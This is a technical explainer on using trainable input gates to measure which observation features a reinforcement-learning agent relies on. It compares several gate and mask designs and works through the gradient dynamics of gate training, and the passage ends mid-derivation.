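# Learned input gates as a measure of which observation features a reinforcement-learning agent relies on

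## Background: agents, observations and four meanings of reliance

A learned input gate is a trainable number between 0 and 1 that multiplies one input of a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers have put such gates in front of the network that picks the program's actions, with one gate for each quantity the program observes. Training adjusts the gates along with the network's weights, moving some gates towards 1 and others towards 0. A plot of the gates over time can be read as a history of what the program came to rely on, but whether that reading is correct depends on what "rely on" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, which give different answers even for a system as simple as a thermostat.

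### The agent, its observations and its return

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation.

Suppose an agent heats one room. It observes four readings, each called a *feature*: thermometer A, thermometer B, the outdoor temperature and the brightness of the room. The two thermometers are identical, hang side by side and always show the same temperature. The agent can leave the heating off or run one of two identical heaters, left or right. Every minute it receives a reward of minus one for each degree between the room's temperature and 20 °C, with a small further penalty if a heater was running.

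Observations of this kind are common in practical applications. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, list sensor readings, system variables and engineered features as typical inputs, and note that only some of them are relevant to the task. Brightness is a *distractor* here because it affects neither the reward nor the temperature of the room. Senapati and Hanna formally split the state into a relevant and an irrelevant part, where the reward and the next value of the relevant part depend only on the current relevant part and the action. A distractor may still respond to the agent's actions. For example, a pilot lamp that lights whenever a heater runs would reflect those actions exactly, but observing it would not help the agent choose them.

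The agent's objective is the return, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define in the standard way as the discounted sum of all future rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose the room is three degrees too cold at the next step, then two, then one, then exactly right. If we leave out the heating charge and set γ = 0.9, the return is −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −5.61.

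The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Many algorithms train two networks together. The *actor* is the policy itself, and only its output reaches the heaters. The *critic* estimates the return that will follow from the current situation, and the training procedure uses those estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

### Equal returns from different inputs

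Three trained thermostat agents each control a heater. The first turns it on when thermometer A reads below 20, the second when thermometer B does, and the third when the average of the two does. During training, all three take the same actions and collect the same rewards, so the owner could not have learned from their returns that they would behave differently if a thermometer failed. One winter, thermometer A sticks at 25. The agent that reads B still holds the room at 20. The agent that reads A never heats again, and the room cools towards the outdoor temperature. The averaging agent heats only when the true temperature is below 15, because the mean of 15 and 25 is 20, so the room settles at about 15.

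Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, documented a case of this in Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They measured *saliency*, a score for how strongly an input affects a network's output, and summed it over each object on the screen. Agents trained with QR-DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action, scored roughly 400 points, about the same as agents trained with the actor–critic methods A2C and PPO. The bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of the saliency in the QR-DQN agents and about 20 per cent in the others. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played much as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks hurt none of the agents.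 The recolouring tests support the saliency figures because the agents with more saliency on the bricks were the ones that failed when the bricks changed colour.

Agents that behave identically on one task can behave differently on a longer one. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, each from a different random start. The networks learned by imitating an optimal driver's decisions and not from reward, so they are only a close analogue of reinforcement-learning agents. The taxi's observation had ten features, including its coordinates, its fuel and the passenger's location. Using a model checker, a tool that computes every possible course of events and its probability, the researchers found that 82 of the networks were certain to complete five jobs and behaved identically while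 doing so. Saliency rankings still differed within this group. Some networks had fuel second and the taxi's x-coordinate third, while others had the reverse order. The researchers then gave five behaviourally identical networks seven jobs instead of five, and the probabilities of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94.

That experiment shows that agents that behave identically under training conditions can behave differently under new ones. The rankings differed by only a few places, and the experiment does not show that they explain the failures.

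A test after training would catch some of these differences, but monitoring during training also shows when they arise. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues saw saliency shift away from the bricks and score display, towards the ball and paddle, before the scores had noticeably risen. The algorithms diverged only afterwards. An engineer who sees an agent starting to rely on a thermometer that is known to jam can occasionally corrupt its readings, or remove it, before training ends.

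### A number attached to each feature

An input gate offers a running figure of this kind. If xᵢ is the value of feature i, and θᵢ is a trainable parameter that belongs to that feature, then in place of xᵢ the network receives

x̃ᵢ = σ(θᵢ) · xᵢ, where σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A parameter of 3 gives a *gate value* of about 0.95, a parameter of 0 gives 0.5, and a parameter of −3 gives about 0.05. A gate value of 0.05 reduces an outdoor reading of 10 degrees to 0.5 before it reaches the network. Senapati and Hanna train the gate parameters on the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, with no extra term, to help agents learn among distractors. Gate designs differ mainly in whether the gate has one value for all observations at a given moment of training (a *fixed gate*) or a small network computes it from each observation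 (a *conditional mask*). The *gate curve* of a feature is its gate value plotted against training time.

Measuring with a fixed gate takes only one parameter per feature and no further experiments. But the gate only scales its feature, and later weights can undo that scaling, so we need evidence to say what the gate's value measures. That evidence has to come from comparing the value with something else, and there are four candidates.

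### Four things "relies on" can mean

*Policy use* is how much the trained agent's actions change when the feature changes. To measure it, a researcher takes a recorded observation, replaces thermometer A's reading with one from another moment, keeps the other features the same, and compares the actor's output before and after. The average change over many observations is the policy use of A. The calculation does not use rewards. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) mentions a measure of this type for prediction models, which records how much predictions change, whether or not accuracy falls.

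*Return dependence* is how much return the trained agent loses when somebody scrambles the feature. Writing J for the average return,

return dependence of i = J(agent) − J(same agent, feature i scrambled).

The counterpart in Fisher and colleagues' work is "model reliance". They scramble a variable so that it keeps its usual spread of values but is unrelated to the outcome, then divide the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 2 means that the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model did not rely on the variable. They also allow a difference in place of the ratio, which suits returns better because a return can be zero or negative, as the thermostat's almost always is. Unlike a prediction model's errors, an agent's wrong actions change the data it receives next. If a wrong action cools the room, the agent's next observations come from situations it may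 hardly have met. The researcher therefore has to run the agent again with the scrambled feature rather than score it on old recordings.

*Task need* belongs to a different kind of experiment, in which the researcher trains a new agent from scratch without the feature:

task need of i = J(agent trained on all features) − J(agent trained without i).

Fisher and colleagues call the equivalent of task need for prediction models "algorithm reliance". They stress that it describes a pair of models and does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. For the same reason, no single *checkpoint* (a copy of the network saved at one moment of training) has a task need, which is a property of the task and the training method. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of brain activity rather than training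 an agent. They treated retraining as the gold standard for importance and found that their gates did not agree with it.

Task need can be negative. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes a small classification problem with a decoy feature that matched the right answer 75 per cent of the time. Standard decision-tree algorithms put the decoy at the root of the tree, so the trees used it heavily and did worse than they would have without it. When a search procedure could discard features, the error fell from 18.8 per cent to zero.

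*Encoding* means that the feature's value can be recovered from the network's internal activations. Researchers usually test for it with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict the value from those activations. Encoding is the most permissive of the four meanings, because a value can be present in the activations without ever affecting an action. A probe may even succeed on a network that has learned nothing, since a wide layer with random weights can pass on most of its input.

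### Two identical thermometers

Suppose the thermostat agent has learned the following policy. If thermometer A shows 20 or more, it leaves the heating off. If A shows less, it runs the left heater when the room is bright and the right heater when the room is dark. It has never learned to use thermometer B.

| Feature | Policy use | Return dependence | Task need | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
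| Thermometer A | high | high | zero | yes |
| Thermometer B | zero | zero | zero | yes |
| Brightness | high | zero | zero | yes |

Changing A from 17 to 23 turns the heater off, and scrambling A makes the heater run at the wrong times, which lowers the return. The same operations on B have no effect. But an agent trained without A would learn to use B and get the same return, so the task need of A is zero, as is the task need of B. The agent still needs one of the two, because the outdoor temperature is a poor guide to the temperature of a heated room.

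John and colleagues worked out this situation for classification. In their example, the correct answer depends on two of five yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and X₄ is always the opposite of X₂. X₁ is needed, as is one of X₂ and X₄, while X₃ and X₅ have no bearing on the answer. John and colleagues call X₁ strongly relevant, meaning that removing it lowers accuracy whatever other features are present. They call X₂ and X₄ weakly relevant, meaning that each contributes when certain other features are missing. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* applies these definitions to exact duplicates and finds that when a strongly relevant feature is copied, the original and the copy are both only weakly relevant. Adding the second thermometer therefore changed the relevance of the first, even though the agent stayed the same.

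Encoding does not distinguish the thermometers either, because A and B give the same readings. If the activations still carry A's reading, and not just whether it is below 20, a probe can recover it. A probe for B predicts the same numbers from the same activations, so it does exactly as well, even though B has no influence on the network.

What the agent learned was also partly luck, and another training run might have settled on B or on the average. Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting, for each variable, the lowest and highest reliance among all models that perform about equally well. For thermometer A, the range would run from zero, in an agent that reads only B, to the full loss from scrambling, in an agent that reads only A. If the highest value for a feature is low, no good agent relies on it much, and if the lowest value is high, every good agent must rely on it heavily. When the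 range is as wide as it is for thermometer A, finding out whether a particular agent relies on the feature requires examining that agent.

Even for a particular agent, the answer can depend on how the researcher removes a feature. Beechey and colleagues discuss a function of two correlated inputs that returns the first and ignores the second, as in the thermometer case. They analyse it with Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features might become known. Suppose the function returns A's reading, which is 17 today against a long-run average of 20, leaving −3 degrees to divide between A and B. If the researcher fills in an unknown reading from its overall distribution, knowing B alone reveals nothing about the output, and A gets all −3. If the researcher instead fills it in based on what is already known, B's reading of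 17 implies that A is also 17. Whichever thermometer comes first then gets the full −3, so each averages −1.5 across the two orders.

Both calculations are correct. The even split describes which readings carry information about the output, and the lopsided one describes which reading the function uses. Policy use, as defined here, corresponds to the lopsided split, but measuring it involves giving the network an A of 17 with a B of 23, a combination that never occurred in training. This mismatch doesn't affect an agent that reads only A. If an agent combines the two readings in some complicated way, the measured change may partly reflect how the network behaves on such unfamiliar combinations.

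### When the action changes and the return does not

Brightness is a distractor by definition, yet the agent's actions depend on it. Because the heaters are identical, choosing between them by the light does not reduce the agent's reward. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. The road to the left is equally long, so the sign influences the car's action but not the distance it travels.

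Return dependence would not detect this habit, but the habit matters once conditions change. If the left heater breaks, the agent leaves the room cold on bright days and still heats it on dark ones. Brightness had zero return dependence in the environment where the researcher measured it, even though the agent already had the habit. Policy use would have detected it. A researcher who cares only about performance under training conditions can ignore such habits, but one who worries about new conditions probably should not.

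*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that Shapley values applied to a policy account for the agent's decisions but not for its performance. Applied to a value function, which is what a critic learns, they account for the critic's predictions and have no relation to performance or behaviour. The outdoor temperature is useful to the thermostat's critic, since a cold night means hours of heating charges. The actor ignores it and follows thermometer A and the light. The statement "the agent relies on the outdoor temperature" is therefore true only of the critic. If the two networks share a single gate for that feature, the gate's curve cannot show this difference.

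## How a learned input gate is built

A programmer can add input gates to an existing agent with a few lines of code in front of its networks. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that is large when a network does its job badly. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and the training procedure then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gate parameters simply join the network's weights in this process. In the design of Senapati and Hanna, with the actor's loss training the gates, the loop looks like this:

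```
theta = 0 for every feature
repeat:
    g = sigmoid(theta)              # 0.5 for every feature at first
    act, giving the actor g * observation
    store the raw observation, the action and the reward
    draw a batch of stored observations s
    critic_loss = loss of the critic given stop_gradient(g) * s
    actor_loss  = loss of the actor given g * s
    adjust the critic's weights to reduce critic_loss
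    adjust the actor's weights and theta to reduce actor_loss
    every 1,000 steps, write g to the log
```

Each gate multiplies one feature of the observation. The memory stores raw observations because the gates keep changing during training, and an observation stored after gating would carry out-of-date gate values. The gates stay in place after training, so the agent still acts on gated observations.

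Starting every gate parameter θ at zero gives all features the same gate value, 0.5, so any later differences between gates come from training. The sigmoid is also steepest at zero, where a small change in θ moves the gate by a quarter as much. A thermometer reading of 17 reaches the untrained network as 8.5, which does little harm because the next layer's weights can double to compensate. But a gate that stays near 0.5 is hard to interpret, because the updates to θ may all have been small, or updates in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

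A closing gate pulls its feature towards zero, so its effect depends on what zero means for that feature. If the programmer has subtracted the average from the thermometer's readings, a closed gate is equivalent to a constant average reading. Raw readings hover around 20, so a gate on them also scales that large constant. Training may then move the gate to adjust the constant rather than in response to the information in the reading.

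### Which loss trains the gate

The stop_gradient instruction treats g as a constant during backpropagation through the critic. The critic still receives gated observations, but its loss cannot change θ. If the instruction is moved to the actor's line, only the critic's loss trains the gate.

This choice changes what the curve measures. Only the thermostat's critic uses the outdoor temperature, so training the gate on the critic's loss can keep it open for that feature even though the policy doesn't use it. The actor's loss is therefore the better choice for measuring which features the policy uses. Even then, the critic can affect the result, because in algorithms such as soft actor–critic (SAC) the actor learns from the critic's estimates, and errors in those estimates can distort the actor's gate.

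Senapati and Hanna found that agents learned stably with one shared set of gates when only the actor's loss or only the critic's trained it. With SAC, giving each network its own gates led to comparable performance. They suggest that the two networks mostly need the same features in these tasks, but the two sets of gates could have differed despite the similar returns. When both losses trained one shared set, the gate values degenerated and returns fell almost to zero. Senapati and Hanna infer that the actor and critic pull the gates in conflicting directions. Separate gates are better for measurement because they add only one parameter per feature and yield a curve for each network.

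### Sharpness, penalties and bounds

A programmer can push gate values closer to 0 or 1 by multiplying the parameter by a constant k before applying the sigmoid, so that g = σ(kθ). A parameter of 0.3 gives a gate value of 0.57 when k is 1 and 0.95 when k is 10. Senapati and Hanna call k the temperature, with higher temperatures giving sharper gates. They kept it at 1 in their main experiments. In a small test problem, they found that very high temperatures made training unstable and produced gates that were close to 0 or 1 but wrong. At θ = 1, the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.2 when k is 1 but about 0.0005 when k is 10, so training barely corrects a gate that moved in the wrong direction early on. A curve that quickly approaches 0 or 1 may do so because of k, so curves from two agents are comparable only if k was the same.

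The programmer can also add to the loss a small penalty that grows with the gate values. Without it, a gate closes only if its feature interferes with learning, so the gate of a harmless but useless feature can stay where it started. The penalty gradually lowers every gate unless keeping it open reduces the task loss enough to compensate. A low value then means that the feature did not help enough to outweigh the penalty, whose size the programmer chose.

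Gates can also have a range other than 0 to 1. With a lower bound above 0, every feature keeps some influence, so the agent can rediscover a feature whose gate fell too early. An upper bound above 1 lets a gate amplify a feature. Either change makes the raw multiplier misleading to a reader who expects 0 to mean "shut off".

### McKee's bounded masks

McKee (2025), in *A Method of Selective Attention for Reservoir Based Agents*, combined a penalty with unusual bounds. The agents used an echo state network, a memory made of randomly connected units whose weights never change. The trained actor and critic read this memory, and each has two hidden layers of 256 units. A trainable first layer could learn small weights for useless inputs, but the weights into this memory are frozen, so only a trainable mask can reduce an input before it enters.

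The simplest version, the vector filter, has one parameter bᵢ per input and multiplies the input by

mᵢ = (5 − 0.25) · σ(bᵢ) + 0.25.

The multiplier mᵢ ranges from 0.25 to 5. A parameter bᵢ of zero gives a multiplier of 2.625, and an input passes through unchanged when its parameter is about −1.67. Even an input the agent has no use for keeps a quarter of its original strength. We can plot σ(bᵢ) instead of mᵢ to compare such a mask with ordinary gates.

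The penalty is the average of all the multipliers times 0.00001, a weight that McKee chose by trying several values. With 32 inputs, lowering one multiplier by 1 reduces the penalty by about 0.0000003. This effect is so small that it matters only for inputs that barely affect the actor's and critic's losses. Because the penalty is an average, each input's share of it shrinks as inputs are added, and McKee notes that larger tasks may need a different weight.

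The second version, Excessively Parameterized Input Concealment (EPIC), replaces bᵢ with a much larger calculation. The programmer draws a list u of random numbers once, four or eight times as long as the list of inputs, and never changes it. A trained matrix W turns u into one number per input:

m = (5 − 0.25) · σ(Wu + b) + 0.25.

Since u is constant, the multipliers are the same for every observation, so EPIC is still a fixed gate. But with 32 inputs and a u four times as long as the input, W contains 4,096 weights, whereas the vector filter has 32 parameters.

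McKee tested these masks on a multi-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to remember which ones gave rewards. The observation also contained 32 random numbers, half of which changed at every step and half only once per episode. Agents without a mask needed about 7,000 to 8,000 episodes to reach a high score. Based on earlier work, McKee expected 500 to 1,500 without the noise. The vector filter halved the number of episodes, and EPIC halved it again. Doubling the length of u made little further difference. With 64 noise inputs the ratios were about the same, and EPIC's advantage was slightly larger.

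A third mask did about as well as the vector filter. It used layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's inputs to a common spread and then multiplies each by a trained factor. McKee added weight decay, which steadily shrinks those factors unless training on the task counteracts this. The factors could also be plotted as curves.

McKee suggests that EPIC learns faster because so many settings of W produce the same good mask that one of them is likely to lie near the starting point. A simpler possibility is that EPIC acts like the vector filter with a far higher learning rate. In plain gradient descent, a training step changes each weight in W in proportion to the matching entry of u, so Wu + b moves 1 + |u|² times as far as b would move alone, where |u|² is the sum of the squared entries of u. For 128 standard random numbers, that factor is about 129. McKee lists one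 learning rate, 0.0001, and reports no vector filter trained at a faster one, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. In either case, when a gate curve falls depends partly on how the programmer parameterised the gate.

McKee concludes that the masks reflect how important the inputs are to the task. The evidence for this is indirect, because the published curves show learning speed, not the multipliers.

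### Masks computed from each observation

McKee developed EPIC after trying conditional masks computed from the state of the memory. Those masks converged to nearly the same multipliers in every state, which suggested that the extra parameters were responsible for the improvement. In the bandit task, though, an input's usefulness never changes. If the thermostat's room had a window, the outdoor temperature might matter only while the window was open, but a fixed gate would have the same value in both cases.

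The problem is worse with images, because a pixel may show the robot in one frame and the background in the next. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2024) puts a small network called the Masker in front of the actor and critic. The Masker has three layers, takes one video frame at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pixel's colours are multiplied by this number. The Masker adds about 0.2 per cent to the agent's parameters and learns only from the critic's loss. Grooten and colleagues also tried masks of only zeros and ones, but these were harder to train.

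If the Masker hides a pixel that the critic needs, the critic's predictions get worse and training opens the mask again. The Masker learns to hide useless pixels largely because of *augmentation*, which alters training data at random. Grooten and colleagues blended each frame with an unrelated photograph, so that irrelevant pixels changed each time a frame was used while the correct prediction stayed the same. They tested agents on six tasks with unfamiliar videos playing in the background. With augmentation, adding the Masker raised the average return from 481 to 664. Without augmentation, it raised the return only from 175 to 183. A mask may therefore stay open over useless features because they didn't disrupt the critic's predictions during training.

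A conditional mask varies with the observation, so a feature has no single mask value to plot during training. The natural substitute is the feature's average mask value over a fixed set of observations. If the set changes, the curve can move because the agent has started visiting new situations, even if the mask network has not changed. For images, the average should be taken over an object rather than a pixel position.

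A harder problem is that every mask value depends on the whole observation. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that such a mask network is therefore not guaranteed to behave sensibly in unfamiliar states. The dependence also affects measurement, because a feature whose mask value is zero can still influence the agent's actions. Suppose a thermostat's mask network always gives brightness a value of 0, but gives thermometer A a value of 1 in a bright room and 0.5 in a dark one. Brightness then changes the agent's actions through the mask on thermometer A. This cannot happen with a fixed gate, because each feature can enter the network only through its own gate.

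Horsch and colleagues respond by masking the connections between pairs of image regions inside the network, where each early masking decision depends on only two regions. Their argument also counts against fixed gates in tasks where the useful variables change from moment to moment. But when the same features are irrelevant throughout the task, a fixed gate loses nothing by staying the same in every situation, and its curve is much easier to interpret.

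### Replacing a feature with noise

A network can undo an ordinary gate by enlarging the weights behind it. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, avoid this with a method called InfoGating, which fills the gap left by the feature with random noise:

x̃ = g · x + (1 − g) · ε,

where ε is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With g = 0.05, the network receives 0.05x + 0.95ε. If a later weight multiplies this by 20 to restore the feature, the result is x + 19ε, and the noise has grown along with the signal. The value of g therefore limits how much the network can learn about x from one observation, which an ordinary gate value does not do. The limit is meaningful only if features have a similar spread to the noise. An unscaled feature that varies by thousands would remain readable at g = 0.05.

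In InfoGating, a separate network computes g for every pixel, and the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the mask values. Tomar and colleagues applied it to several kinds of learning, including Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of each action from recorded experience. The mask hid everything when λ was too high and nothing when it was too low. The height of a curve of average mask values would therefore depend on λ, but the order in which features closed could still be informative. A programmer could also use the same mixture with one trainable g per feature, which would keep the noise and be easier to interpret because the gate is fixed.

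In the standard version of their method, Tomar and colleagues trained the main network on a mixture of masked and unmasked images, which improved results considerably, and then tested the agent without the mask. The agent could therefore use pixels that the mask would have hidden, so the mask shows which information was enough for the task but not necessarily everything the agent used.

They also reversed the objective, training an adversarial mask network to make the main network perform badly while hiding as little as possible. With the two identical thermometers, an ordinary penalised mask can hide thermometer B without hurting performance, since A supplies the same reading. Hiding only A would not hurt performance either, because the network still receives B, so an adversarial mask has to hide both. The adversarial mask is therefore meant to find every input that carries useful information,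 rather than the smallest sufficient set an ordinary mask is meant to find.

### Selecting inputs outright

Hard selection passes a feature on unchanged or replaces it with zero, which removes the question of scale. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) use hard selection in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* to decide which past and present readings an agent needs. Their method, MOSE, computes a score for each reading, passes the score through a sigmoid and keeps the reading if the result reaches a trained threshold. All readings start out selected.

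A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the score usually doesn't change the decision. Xu and colleagues therefore use a *straight-through estimator*, which passes the hard decision to the network but uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place during backpropagation. The selector still receives every reading, so it can bring back one that it dropped earlier.

The scores depend on the recent history, which makes MOSE a conditional mask. The number to plot for each feature is the share of a fixed set of observations in which the selector keeps it. As with the Masker, a dropped reading can still influence actions by changing which others are kept. MOSE also gives the value-estimating network the list of selected readings so that it can distinguish a missing reading from a true zero, but this list can carry information about what was dropped. Xu and colleagues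 also tested a simpler variant with one trained score per reading, which is a hard fixed gate, and it performed worse than the full method. The variant's curves would jump between 0 and 1, so the distance between score and threshold would be more informative to log.

Xu and colleagues compared the selected readings with a smallest sufficient set in artificial environments with known causes and effects. Over training, the selector kept fewer readings from outside that set but also dropped more from inside it. They note that some of these apparent mistakes may be harmless, because there can be more than one smallest sufficient set.

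### Counting connections

Automatic Noise Filtering, described by Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, works without a gate. It first deletes a random 80 per cent of the connections between the features and the first layer. With 256 units in that layer, each feature keeps about 51 connections. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm removes the 5 per cent of remaining connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number at random. A new connection survives if training increases its weight quickly enough.

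The quantity to plot is the number of connections each feature has, counted separately for the actor and the critic. In a simulated running task where 90 per cent of the features were noise, Grooten and colleagues found that the average count in one critic network rose for relevant features and fell for noise. In a second experiment, they shuffled the features every million steps. The count for relevant features dropped almost to its starting level after each shuffle and then recovered, so the measure can track changes in which features are relevant.

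These counts are relative because the total number of connections is fixed, so one feature can gain connections only if others lose them. The counts also depend on units. If the thermostat's programmer recorded the outdoor temperature in thousandths of a degree, the network would need only tiny weights to use it, and the algorithm would remove those connections first.

### Relevance coefficients before trained gates

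The idea of measuring a unit's importance by multiplying its output goes back to at least 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for a way to trim small networks. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a complete pass through the training data for every unit. To save time, they imagined a coefficient α on each input and hidden unit, where α = 1 leaves the unit alone and α = 0 removes it. The slope of the error at α = 1 then gives an estimate of what removal would cost:

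relevance of i ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, at αᵢ = 1.

Backpropagation computes this slope for all units at once. The coefficients stay fixed at 1, and Mozer and Smolensky describe them as a notational convenience.

One test of the estimate used a network with four inputs. The first input matched the correct answer perfectly, the second and third had correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with it, and the fourth was unrelated. The network needed only the first input, but its weights roughly followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The relevance estimates were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, which correctly singled out the first input. Judging importance by the weights would have overrated the second and third inputs.

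In another test, a network sorted drawings of trains using seven features, although either of two pairs of features was enough. Repeatedly removing the least relevant input left one of these pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have done so in 9.5 per cent. As with the duplicate thermometers, a feature missing from the final network could still be useful for the task.

Other researchers at the time were adding penalties that shrank unneeded weights and units during training, much as McKee's penalty shrinks a mask. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this because they found it hard to balance the penalty against the main error. In the 1990s, David MacKay and Radford Neal developed automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method that estimates from the data how large the weights leaving each input should be. If an input does not help, its estimate shrinks, and so do its weights.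 The estimate describes the weights themselves, so they cannot grow to cancel it as they can cancel a gate.

A trained gate uses the same slope as Mozer and Smolensky's estimate. They left the coefficient at 1 and took the slope as the measurement, whereas gradient descent uses the slope to change the gate's value, which the curve records. Once a gate settles between its limits, the slope is no longer informative because it is close to zero even for a feature that the agent needs. Mozer and Smolensky had a related problem with squared error, whose slope vanishes as a network's answers become correct, so they switched to absolute error to measure relevance.

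## How training moves a gate

Gradient descent moves a gate's parameter θ against the slope of the loss, and the chain rule splits that slope into three factors. With g = σ(θ) for the gate value and x̃ = g·x for the gated reading, as before, the slope for one example is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x̃ · x · g(1 − g).

The first factor is how much the loss L changes when the gated reading changes. The second, x, converts a change in the gate into a change in the gated reading. The third is the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 when the gate is 0.5.

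Suppose thermometer A reads three degrees below its average, so x = −3, and each unit added to the gated reading would raise the loss by 0.2. At g = 0.5, the product is 0.2 × (−3) × 0.25 = −0.15. With a step size of 0.01, θ rises by 0.0015 and the gate moves from 0.5 to about 0.5004. The gate opens because a colder reading would lower the loss, and opening the gate makes this reading colder.

The first factor depends on the weights behind the gate. If weight wⱼ carries the gated feature to unit j of the first layer, the chain rule also gives

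∂L/∂θ = (1 − g) · Σⱼ wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ.

The gradient on a gate is therefore computed from the gradients on the weights applied to its feature, each multiplied by its weight. It provides no separate information about whether the feature is useful.

### A regression with one distractor

Senapati and Hanna work through these updates in a small regression problem, since training a critic amounts to solving regressions repeatedly. The target is Y = mX + c, where X has a standard normal distribution. A distractor D is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and has no bearing on Y. They average each update over infinitely many examples, so a shortage of data cannot cause any harm the distractor does.

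Their first proposition covers a model that sees only X and predicts w₀ + w₁X. With step size η, the updates are

w₀ ← w₀ − η(w₀ − c)
w₁ ← w₁ − η(w₁ − m).

Each weight closes a fixed fraction of its remaining distance to the right answer at every step.

The second proposition adds the distractor without a gate, so that the model predicts w₀ + w₁X + w₂D. The update for w₁ stays the same, but the other two weights become entangled:

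w₀ ← w₀ − η(w₀ + w₂/2 − c)
w₂ ← w₂ − η(w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2).

The 1/2 is the average of D and the 1/3 is the average of D². Because the average of D is not zero, the term w₂D can supply part of the constant c while w₀ is still approaching c. Eventually w₀ reaches c and w₂ reaches 0, but slowly. Solving the two equations together shows that the most persistent part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than in the model without D. At η = 0.01, that part takes roughly 1,050 steps to halve instead of 69.

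The third proposition puts a gate on each feature, so the model predicts w₀ + g₁w₁X + g₂w₂D. Write E₁ = g₁w₁ − m and E₂ = w₀/2 + g₂w₂/3 − c/2. These are the prediction error multiplied by X and by D respectively, averaged over the data. The updates are

w₀ ← w₀ − η(w₀ + g₂w₂/2 − c)
w₁ ← w₁ − η · g₁ · E₁
w₂ ← w₂ − η · g₂ · E₂
θ₁ ← θ₁ − η · w₁ · g₁(1 − g₁) · E₁
θ₂ ← θ₂ − η · w₂ · g₂(1 − g₂) · E₂.

E₁ is negative while the model uses X too little. If w₁ is positive, θ₁ then rises and the gate opens. If w₁ starts out negative, opening the gate would make the prediction worse, so the gate falls until w₁ crosses zero, even though the feature is useful.

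For the distractor, the direction the gate moves depends on w₂E₂, which is the sum of w₂(w₀ − c)/2 and g₂w₂²/3. The second term is never negative and pushes the gate down whenever the distractor contributes anything. Senapati and Hanna conclude that the updates typically drive the distractor's gate towards zero, without anyone specifying which input is the distractor.

They also ran the regression from 50 random starts, with initial weights between −0.71 and 0.71 and both gates at 0.5. The step size was 0.01, and each batch had 5,000 examples. The gated model converged faster and more steadily than the ungated one. They plotted the loss but not the gates, so the experiment does not show that the distractor's gate closed.

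The updates suggest that the gate need not have closed. A gate of 0.5 halves the distractor's contribution for a given weight and halves the speed at which that weight learns, so the contribution changes at about a quarter of its ungated speed. If w₀ and w₂ both start at zero and c is 1, the distractor's contribution peaks at about 0.34 times D without a gate and about 0.11 times D with the gate at 0.5. The half-open gate also has drawbacks, because it slows the learning of X at first and makes the distractor's small remaining contribution fade more slowly. But over a middle stretch of training, a gate that barely moves from 0.5 could lower the loss.

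### Where gates stall

A gate cannot move while its weight w is zero, because w multiplies the whole update. This only delays the gate of a useful feature, since the weight can still grow and the gate can then move. A distractor's gate can stay stuck permanently, because as its weight w₂ shrinks, the distractor does less harm and the update to its gate shrinks toward zero.

A gate also moves slowly near 0 or 1, where g(1 − g) is small. At a gate value of 0.98, the sigmoid's slope is about a thirteenth of its value at 0.5. Zhou and Liu (2026) encountered this in *EEGHyena2*, where they gated the electrodes and frequency bands used by a program that reconstructs text from recordings of readers' brain activity. Every gate started at 0.982 and ended training between 0.980 and 0.985. Zhou and Liu warn that this doesn't show the inputs were equally informative, because the gates may have changed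 little whatever the inputs contained.

The weight behind an open gate still learns at nearly full speed, so the network can reduce its use of the feature without moving the gate. But when a gate is nearly closed, the factor g slows the weight's learning as well. If training closes the gate of a useful feature by mistake, both the gate and the weight are therefore slow to restore it.

### A distractor's gate can rise first

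Suppose w₀ = 0, c = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and the distractor's gate is at 0.5. Then

E₂ = 0/2 + (0.5 × 0.5)/3 − 1/2 ≈ −0.417,

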